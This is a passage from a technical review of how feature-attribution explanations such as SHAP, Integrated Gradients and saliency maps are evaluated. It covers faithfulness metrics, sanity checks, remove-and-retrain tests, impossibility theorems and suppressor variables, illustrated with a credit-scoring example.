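Infidelity subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the change in the model's score that the attribution predicts with the actual change. Sufficiency is the drop in score after keeping only the features that the explanation marks as important, and comprehensiveness is the drop after removing them. Lower is better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

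For example, the model $s(x) = 0.6\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ gives the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. One explanation of the score is feature 1, and another is feature 3.

| Named feature | Score with it alone | Sufficiency | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks feature 1 above feature 3 because feature 1 supports more of the score by itself. Comprehensiveness reverses the order because feature 2 fully replaces feature 1 when it is removed, so the score doesn't drop.

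Infidelity, where lower is better, can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders depending on which perturbations are used. The attribution (0, 0, 0.4) lists the loss from removing each feature separately, while the Shapley values are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If every perturbation removes one feature, the separate losses have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values 0.06. If all seven ways of removing one, two or three features are equally likely, the separate losses have an infidelity of 0.103 and the Shapley values 0.051.

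Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different attribution first. Their example compares three attributions for the same output of a model with four on/off features. Switching a feature on never lowers this model's score, so the disagreement does not depend on an erratic model.

### What the word leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting a measure into three choices. Someone has to decide which inputs to compare with the explained one, how to assess the model's response to each comparison, and how to combine the assessments. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

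$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ the aggregation. They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five are enough to show the pattern:

| Measure | Comparison inputs | Assessment | Aggregation |
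|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Squared gap between predicted and actual change, made negative | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size, replaced by reference values | Drop in score, paired with the sum of the set's attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the named features | Drop in score | Single value |
| Sufficiency | Named features alone | Drop in score, made negative | Single value |
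| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored step by step | Score | Mean |

From this they argue that faithfulness is one requirement with parts left blank. The argument has three premises:

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate.
2. An attribution or a list of named features does not fix its own claim. Naming feature 1 may mean that the output depends on it, or that it is enough to support the output. A score of 0.3 may predict a change in output or merely place a feature in a ranking.
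3. The purpose of the explanation supplies the missing claim.

Several measures can therefore be legitimate, and whoever picks one must show that it suits the use. Shanklin and colleagues try to show this for American credit-refusal notices, whose purpose narrows the choice of reference.

The premise about definite claims is hard to deny. A defender of Shapley values might dispute the next premise, since a Shapley value has an exact definition and could be read as claiming only what that definition states. On that reading, any correctly calculated Shapley value is faithful by definition, and nobody needs a measure. People measure faithfulness to find out whether something further is true, such as whether changing a feature would change the decision, and they can't tell from the Shapley value alone which further claim to test.

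Shanklin and colleagues also reject two other accounts of why the measures disagree. The first is that they all measure a single quantity imperfectly. The example with three features supports the rejection, because sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree there even without sampling error. The second is that people hold rival ideas of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share a standard, since each checks a claim against the model's outputs. This reply is weaker, because their framework admits only measures that work this way. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process. Two networks can produce identical outputs by different processes, and none of the eight measures could tell them apart.

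Potyka and colleagues argue instead that faithfulness can be defined formally, and that some methods don't meet the definition. For continuous features, their definition requires that a small increase in a feature with a positive score raise the output, and that the size of the score be proportional to the change in output. They prove that if the model is also smooth, any method with equally strong guarantees about signs must agree with the gradient's signs. In their tests on logistic regression, where they knew the right answer, LIME and SHAP sometimes failed, although LIME did well overall.

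Potyka and colleagues' definition still involves choices. They describe a classifier that flags values far from zero, with a probability of 0.56 at −0.5, 0.50 at 0 and 0.73 at 1. Raising the feature from −0.5 first lowers the probability and then raises it, so no single sign is correct over the whole range, and the definition has to specify a neighbourhood. They also acknowledge other ways to quantify a feature's impact. They chose a claim about small changes and showed which methods get it right, but a borrower who is £15,000 short of the required income needs a claim about a larger change.

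This makes the two views easier to reconcile. An explanation's purpose can determine what it should claim, and a measure can then be wrong about whether that claim is true. Surrogate accuracy, for example, is the wrong measure of whether a model ignores ethnicity. In other cases, whether a measure is at fault depends on the question being asked. Deletion tests reward explanations that name a suppressor variable, which is a fault only if the explanation is supposed to describe the world rather than the model.

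### Sanity checks for saliency maps

One influential test is less demanding than any of these measures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if random numbers replace the network's learned weights. They randomised the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also randomised single layers separately. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

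Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking took the sign of each score into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

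Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method could fail the check because of the task chosen. In a photograph with one central object, an untrained network may respond to that object too, so two similar maps could both be correct. They put pairs of photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by only one of the two photographs. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one, so it passed the check. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that the check is strict enough to help anyone choose between methods.

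Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with using the check to rank methods. Maps score better the more they change, and the paper proved that uninformative random maps do extremely well when change is measured with SSIM, a common index of structural similarity between images. Randomising the top of a network also leaves the lower layers intact, and those layers already determine which parts of an image the network can respond to. In a network whose connections skip layers, the class scores after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores, and a faithful map should barely change if the network has barely changed. Guided Backpropagation also beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs image regions in order of importance and tracks the model's output.

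The argument about intact layers does not apply to a map that stays the same when every weight is random, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection might. Researchers still run the randomisation check in 2026, usually alongside other tests. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report at least one sanity check, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses randomisation as a "complementary diagnostic tool", and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work.

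The result can still depend on the choice of similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, which looks like a clear failure, but the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. *Hidden Monotonicity* reports a similar conflict for one method, where the pixel rankings before and after randomising the last three layers had a correlation of about 1.00, while SSIM was only about 0.5.

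### Remove and retrain

Deletion tests have a different weakness. They may give an attribution a high score because deleting the pixels it ranks highest makes the image unfamiliar to the network, even if the network hadn't relied on those pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used no explanation to choose pixels, and instead replaced a random 90% of those in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

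Their remedy was ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, they removed the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image. They then trained five networks from scratch at each level and measured their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

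On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, at every level of pixel removal tested. Averaging each method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image did not bring it above random choice. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random.

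Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains. This matters if features are redundant. In the model with $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a network retrained without feature 1 could use feature 2 instead, and its accuracy would not show whether the original network had relied on feature 1. Hooker and colleagues expected that removing more and more features would eventually reveal groups of redundant features. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

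*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a more damaging problem. Blurring a finished saliency map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though the blur doesn't use the model and so cannot add information about it. Another smoothing filter improved the result in 74. On ROAD, a later variant designed to remove some of ROAR's biases, the counts were 78 and 76.

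Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution can score better on ROAR while losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each set by a coin flip, and its label is a copy of pixel 1. An attribution marks whichever pixel the model relies on, which is pixel 2 half the time. If we process the attribution so that it always marks pixel 1, it no longer contains any information about the model. Its score still improves, because ROAR now always removes the pixel that contains the label.

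The shape of the removed region has a similar effect in real photographs. Song and colleagues removed 90% of each bird photograph at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, without using any information about a model. The retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy with scattered pixels missing and 5.3% with the rectangle missing. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the advantage of those two methods may therefore come from the shape of their maps, and random blocks would have been a fairer control than random pixels.

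## What attributions can reveal about a model's behaviour, and asking the model directly

An attribution alone does not justify conclusions about how a small change to an input would affect a model's output, because it compares the input with a reference that may be far away. For example, a refused borrower who learns that income contributed 24 points cannot infer from this alone that a slightly higher income would raise the score, although it would in the bank's model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that inferences of this kind can be no better than random guessing. Their theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

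### The theorem and its premises

The theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so the attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(R)]$. Here $R$ is the reference, either a single input or a random draw from a distribution.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
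3. The reference reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest. The user asks about inputs near $x$, but $R$ sometimes falls elsewhere.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near $x$ and another way farther off. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

For a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity together leave no freedom. The attribution of feature $i$ has to be $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(R_i)]$.

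Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user sees an attribution and answers a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether the output rises when a certain feature rises slightly. Any rule for doing this can be written as a function $h$ that turns an attribution $\phi$ into a probability of answering yes. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and specificity is the probability of answering no when no is correct, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem is that every rule satisfies

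$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. These add up to 1, and no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total.

The proof constructs two models that the user cannot tell apart. One rises near $x$ and the other falls there. The attribution depends on the average output at the reference, and we can change each model outside a neighbourhood of $x$ without changing it inside. If the reference lands in the changed region with probability $p$, raising the output there by $c$ lowers the attribution by $cp$. We can therefore adjust the models until both have the same attribution $\phi$. The rule then returns yes with probability $h(\phi)$ for both, so its sensitivity is at most $h(\phi)$ and its specificity at most $1 - h(\phi)$. With several features,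 linearity lets us adjust for each one separately.

### An example with one feature

Suppose the model is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, the explained input is $x = 1$, and the reference is either 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The output at 1 is $a - 1$ and the average output at the reference is $0.64a$, so the attribution is $0.36a - 1$. The slope at 1 is $2a - 1$. When $a = 1$, the attribution is −0.64 but the slope is +1, so a user would be wrong to conclude from the negative score that raising the feature would lower the output. The signs differ for every $a$ between 0.5 and about 2.78.

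A wrong sign does not yet make the attribution worthless. If the user knew that the model had exactly this form, they could solve $0.36a - 1 = -0.64$, find that $a = 1$ and work out the slope. This stops working once the model could also be a straight line:

| Model | Output at 1 | Average output at the reference | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2 - x$ | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0.11 |
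| $0.64(1 - x)$ | 0 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.064 |

The user now sees the same output, average and attribution for both models, although one is rising and the other is falling.

The position of the reference also matters. In the example, a reference of 0.95 would give attributions of about +0.048 and −0.032, which have the correct signs. When the reference is nearby, the attribution directly compares two neighbouring inputs, and the theorem no longer applies.

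### Do trained networks behave this badly?

One objection is that the theorem describes a worst case. Its proof uses two models built to be indistinguishable, but real networks learn from data, and nobody designs them to make their explanations fail. We can't infer from the bound how often a SHAP user would go wrong in practice.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* tested this on ordinary trained networks with two tasks. One was recourse, which means determining whether changing a feature would move the output in the desired direction. The other was detecting whether a model relied on a spurious feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME did better in some comparisons. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME because they are not complete, and both concentrate on inputs near the explained one.

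These results weaken the objection, since nobody chose the networks to be difficult. They don't remove it, because two tasks can't establish how common the failure is, and other questions may be easier. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for features inside a model with the effect of changing those features directly. Most associations between the two were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and how closely attribution methods agreed with each other did not track how closely they matched the measured effects. The attributions found an inserted sentiment signal at a rate well above chance, but they failed to locate deletions.

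If we take Shapley values to mean only what their definition states, we can defend the calculation, but we still have to accept the theorem's point about inferring a model's behaviour from them. A bank that wants borrowers to rely on attributions when deciding what to change needs some reason to think that this inference doesn't fail for its model, and the attributions can't provide one.

### What a user has to know about the model

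Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out what kind of background knowledge would be enough. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the user considers possible. The prediction at $x_0$ narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the models that give the same output there. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the models for which that explanation would also be correct. They call the explanation informative if, on a large enough random sample $S$ of inputs, it can exclude some pattern of outputs that the prediction had left open:

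$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

Here $|_S$ means we look only at the models' outputs on the sample. The results depend on how complicated the possible models are. The table includes anchors, which are rules such as "income below £35,000 and less than three years of history", and, for each rule, the share of matching inputs that receive the same decision.

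| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
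| Counterfactual without a guarantee that it is the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

The negative results all arise because a sufficiently flexible model can match a given explanation through its behaviour on a tiny part of the input space, while behaving in any way at all on the sample. Explaining more inputs doesn't help, because the model can match any finite number of explanations in the same way. For sums of one-feature functions, SHAP reports each function's contribution exactly, but it remains uninformative if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. For example, income's contribution at £30,000 would imply nothing about its contribution at £31,000.

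These results extend the impossibility to methods that are not complete, and they qualify the success of gradients in the experiments. A gradient gives the correct slope at one point, but the slope might reverse immediately afterwards, so a positive gradient alone does not guarantee an increase over a step of any given size. If the slope at that point is $s$ and it cannot change by more than $\beta$ per unit, a step of size $t$ changes the output by at least $st - \beta t^2/2$. When $s$ is positive, every step shorter than $2s/\beta$ therefore increases the output.

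A counterfactual is informative even for very complicated models if it is provably the nearest input with a different decision, because every closer input must then get the original decision. Most programs find counterfactuals with a heuristic search, which doesn't prove that they are the nearest. Anchors without exceptions are similarly informative, because every input in the region they cover gets the same decision.

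Under the definition of "informative", an explanation that excludes nothing with certainty is uninformative, even though it might make some models much less likely. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions for future work. An explanation is informative if it restricts the model's outputs in any region, however small, so it may still have no practical use. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can serve as heuristics for exploring data or debugging. For high-risk decisions, they recommend also telling recipients about the model's complexity.

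A guarantee is also possible for some questions about a whole model. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero at every data point even though the model's output depends on it. Their example is a model for data that lie on a ring. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. A small average then guarantees that the feature has little influence on the model over the shuffled data. The guarantee holds for KernelSHAP even if its estimates of the true Shapley values are poor. However, it describes the model's behaviour over shuffled data, which may include combinations of values that never occur in practice.

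### Other properties that conflict

Someone who wants advice from an explanation will probably also want similar people to receive similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that these goals can conflict for every attribution method, including gradients. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever the person can make a change that improves the output enough, it points towards such a change, and robust if it varies continuously with the input.

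Suppose the model is $f(x) = x^2$, and a person can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Moving left achieves this from any starting point up to 0.25, and moving right achieves it from −0.25 upwards. If the sign of the attribution is to show which way to move, it must be negative below −0.25, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25, where it gives no direction even though the person can reach the goal by moving either way. For example, SmoothGrad gives the attribution $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

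Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects profile photographs if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. When the two are equally bright, the user can fix the picture by darkening either one, but the gradient methods give every pixel a score of zero. LIME and SHAP also produce unhelpful flat maps.

Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it is available, so they cannot always be continuous, and two nearly identical borrowers may get quite different advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting all the directions that work instead of choosing one. They also prove that recourse and continuity are compatible if the person can change any feature and the acceptable inputs form a convex region, meaning that every blend of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The accepted applicants in the bank's model form such a region, because the lending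 condition is equivalent to $(2x_1 + 5)(x_2 + 3) \ge 70$. The nearest accepted applicant in straight-line distance is therefore unique and changes continuously with the borrower's details.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, derive a different limit from the fact that many explanations are linear approximations. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model to the explained one. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of linear models and $\ell$ the error at an input. The distance between the explained model and the nearest linear one is

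$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f, g, x)$$

However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least this distance. In the bank's model, the applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years of history scores 45, and the one with neither scores 5. Those with only the income or only the history score 23 and 15. The first two scores add up to 50 and the other two to 38, but a linear model always gives the two pairs equal totals. The sizes of its four errors must therefore add up to at least 12 points, so every linear explanation is wrong by at least 3 points for at least one of these applicants. Han and colleagues conclude that it is "futile" to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. Their theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of the distance.

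If two features carry nearly the same information, retraining a model can change which one it mostly relies on. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can match each model, stay the same across runs and put every pair in order. A fixed ranking that orders every pair will contradict at least one of the models. They verified the proof in Lean and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between interchangeable features. This suits a scientist who wants to know about the data, but a borrower faces only one model, and an attribution can be right about that model even if retraining would change it. The paper also wrongly describes the earlier theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot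 coexist. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

The broadest result concerns explanations of everything a model does. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that no model can perform well in a complex environment and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. The proof measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The result applies only to complete faithfulness, so it does not rule out a true answer to a narrow question.

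### Asking the model

We can easily tell the two models $x^2 - x$ and $0.64(1 - x)$ apart near the explained input by running both at 1.1. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the user wants to know, then evaluating the model repeatedly to find out. For example, if the refused borrower had £5,000 more income, the model would give $f(3.5, 2) = 50$, which is below 60, so the borrower still wouldn't get the loan. This check takes one evaluation and needs no reference, path or surrogate. However, the borrower cannot run the bank's model, so the bank or an auditor has to do it.

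A question about a whole range of inputs takes more work. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by some amount up to $d$ could raise the output by at least $e$. We try $n$ amounts at random and answer yes if any of them gives an output above the original. This test never raises a false alarm, because we have seen the increase ourselves. It can miss an increase, and to limit that risk we need to know that the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output has risen by $e$ at some point, it must still be above its original value for a distance of $e/L$ on either side. A random trial therefore lands in that stretch with a probability of at least $2e/(Ld)$, and

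$$\text{sensitivity} \ge 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2e}{Ld}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $e = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, each trial succeeds with probability at least 0.4, so five trials give a sensitivity of about 92%. The factor of 2 assumes that the stretch fits inside the range on both sides. If the output rises above its original value only just before the far end, half of the stretch is missing and five trials give a sensitivity of about 67%.

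The cost grows quickly if several features may change together, because a random trial has to be close to the right value on all of them at once. If $L$ limits how much the output can change when every feature moves by at most one unit, the chance of success falls from 0.4 to $0.4^k$ for $k$ features:

| Features changed together | Chance of success per trial | Trials for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
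| 1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 224 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | about 22,000 |

For ten features, 20,000 trials give about 88%. That is practical for a small credit model but not for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Testing the ten features one at a time would take only 50 trials, but would miss any improvement that requires changing two features together.

Direct querying still requires us to choose a neighbourhood and a bound on steepness, $L$. The user's question often determines the neighbourhood, as when a borrower can realistically earn only £5,000 more. The bound is harder to justify. If the true limit is 10 rather than 1, each trial is guaranteed only a 0.04 probability of success, and reaching 92% takes 63 trials instead of five, so an analyst who wrongly assumed a limit of 1 would stop far too early. If there is no limit, the output could spike between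 any two tested points, and no number of trials could exclude an increase. An increase we find is certain whatever we assume about $L$, but ruling one out for every input in the range requires a logical proof.

LIME and KernelSHAP also query the model repeatedly, but they use the answers to estimate a whole list of important features. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, calculate how much information such a list requires. If $k$ of $d$ features matter and every combination is equally likely, identifying the right combination takes

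$$H = \log_2 \binom{d}{k}$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each query supplies only a limited amount of information, $C$, so reliable identification takes at least $H/C$ queries. Below that number, no algorithm can reliably recover the list, however cleverly it analyses the answers.

Finding the five regions that matter in an image with 50 regions takes 21 bits of information. Dividing the same image into 200 regions raises this to 31 bits. If each query supplied at most half a bit, the minimum would rise from 43 queries to 63. A more detailed saliency map can therefore be less reliable than a coarse one made with the same number of queries. Karakaya and Ercetin also found query budgets at which an ideal algorithm could recover the right features, but the kinds of regression that LIME and KernelSHAP use could not. Their calculation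 simplifies by treating the model's departures from a straight line as random noise. A model's interactions between features are not random, and an analyst can test for them with further queries.

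## Explaining the model or explaining the world

When an attribution gives the refused borrower's income 24 points, a loan officer could take this to mean three things. The first is that the model's output depends on income. The second is that income is associated with the target, the outcome the bank trained its model to predict, so people who earn more also repay more often. The third is that income affects repayment, so a pay rise would make this borrower safer to lend to. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that used attributions to rank features by their importance for the phenomenon under study, and argue that no standard attribution method supports such a ranking without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

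### A feature that helps the model but is unrelated to the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use a problem with two features to show how far these claims can come apart. The target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ follow bell curves. Let their variances be 0.8 and 0.5 and their correlation 0.8. Only $x_1$ contains any trace of the target, but $x_2$ gives a clue to how much noise $x_1$ contains. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ is $0.8\sqrt{0.8/0.5}\,x_2$, or about $1.01x_2$, and the best linear classifier subtracts this from $x_1$. With the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1, it computes

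$$f(x) = 0.70x_1 - 0.71x_2$$

and predicts 1 if the result is positive. The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises accuracy from 87% with $x_1$ alone to 97%. With $x_2$ alone, no classifier can do better than a coin flip.

A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves prediction, because it lets the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts for age. The output then depends on age, although age is not associated with the disease. Blood pressure is associated with the disease, but if the disease raises blood pressure, lowering it with a drug will not cure the disease.

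Even the claim that the output depends on a feature can be ambiguous. In their other example, $x_1 = y - x_2$, and the best model adds the two features to recover $y$ exactly. If we edit only the entry for $x_2$, the output changes by the same amount. But if $x_2$ itself rises by 1 in the world, $x_1$ falls by 1 and the output doesn't change.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if, whenever its score marks a feature as important, that feature is associated with the target:

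$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not statistically independent of". The converse is not required, so a method that gives every feature a score of zero meets the requirement. Haufe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the outputs of many explanation methods on the two-feature problem. The table shows the results for a patient with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. It uses Haufe and colleagues' feature labels and a reference of zero for methods that need one.

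| Method | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, interventional | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Change in the nearest counterfactual | −0.49 | +0.49 |
| Accuracy lost if the column is shuffled | 47 points | 16 points |

Age should score zero under the statistical association property, but LIME and Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation give it a nonzero score. So do partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature. This happens even though the classifier is linear, so making a model simpler does not remove the problem. Wilming and colleagues also found methods that give age exactly zero. One of them, the M-plot, averages the output over real cases that share the feature's value. All the successful methods use the correlations in the data, but conditional SHAP uses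 them too and still fails.

Deletion tests miss the problem because the classifier needs the suppressor, age. Setting age to its average lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%, and shuffling the column lowers it to 81%. Retraining without age, as ROAR does, also gives 87%. An attribution that ranks age highly is therefore faithful if it is taken to mean that the model's performance depends on age. These tests don't measure whether age by itself is related to the disease.

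### Whether such attributions can serve their purposes

According to Haufe and colleagues, people use attributions to find faults in models and data, to make scientific discoveries and to choose interventions, and all three uses require the statistical association property. Their argument is persuasive when an expert compares the attributions with what they know about the subject. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might reject an excellent model because it uses age. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the same risk with photographs. A model may respond to a watermark only to subtract it from the picture, and a developer who tries to correct this could make the model worse.

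But an engineer who wants to know what happens if the age column is corrupted needs the non-zero score. The model makes about six times as many errors when the column is shuffled, so a score of zero would wrongly suggest that the column could fail safely.

The model could pass or fail an audit for age discrimination. Two patients with the same blood pressure and different ages get different outputs, which a rule may forbid. Yet across all patients, the output is independent of age. If a regulator saw the attribution score for age and made the hospital delete the age column, the new model would rely on blood pressure alone, which has a correlation of 0.53 with age. Healthy older people would then get more false alarms than healthy younger ones. The attribution correctly shows that the model uses age, but the regulator also needs to know what the model uses it for.

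For scientific discovery, the statistical association property can be too strict. Suppose two independent coin flips are each recorded as 1 or −1, and the target is their product. Each flip alone is independent of the target, although together they determine it. A method that marks either flip as important therefore lacks the property, even though turning over either coin would always change the target. Haufe and colleagues report that other researchers hope to use explanations to discover complex interactions between genes that are related to a disease. A method with the property would miss a pure interaction of this kind. For this reason, Martin and Haufe (2026) accept in *cc-Shapley* that scoring features one at a time is not enough.

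So not every purpose on the list requires the property. Haufe and colleagues are right about the narrower point that a high score from these methods is not evidence that the feature is related to the target.

### Faithful to the model but not to the data

Defenders of attributions can reply that a score may describe a model correctly without describing the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that whether people need a description of the model or of the data depends on their purpose, and supports this with two experiments. The first used a logistic regression that predicted which borrowers on the site LendingClub would default. Applicants could replace up to ten of their features with average values, starting with those an attribution ranked highest. Their predicted risk fell far more when they followed interventional SHAP values than when they followed conditional ones,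 which also credit features the model does not use.

In the second experiment, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values recovered more of those 40 because they spread credit across correlated genes when the model had used only some of them.

The loan experiment gave interventional values an advantage because it changes a model's inputs and measures its output, which is close to how those values are defined. It does not show that any applicant would become more likely to repay. The gene experiment supports using conditional values to look for candidates, but its simulation did not deliberately include suppressors, which can make conditional values misleading too.

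If scores describe models, equally good models can have different scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens on 24 datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and criminal justice. It trained four kinds of decision-tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each dataset, with three random seeds. It then kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, an average of 68.3%, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models.

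In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.676 between two tree ensembles but 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. In census data, the tree ensemble XGBoost and the logistic regression classified the incomes of 200 people identically, but XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag one model and not the other.

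Several features of the design make it hard to attribute the whole gap to the type of model:

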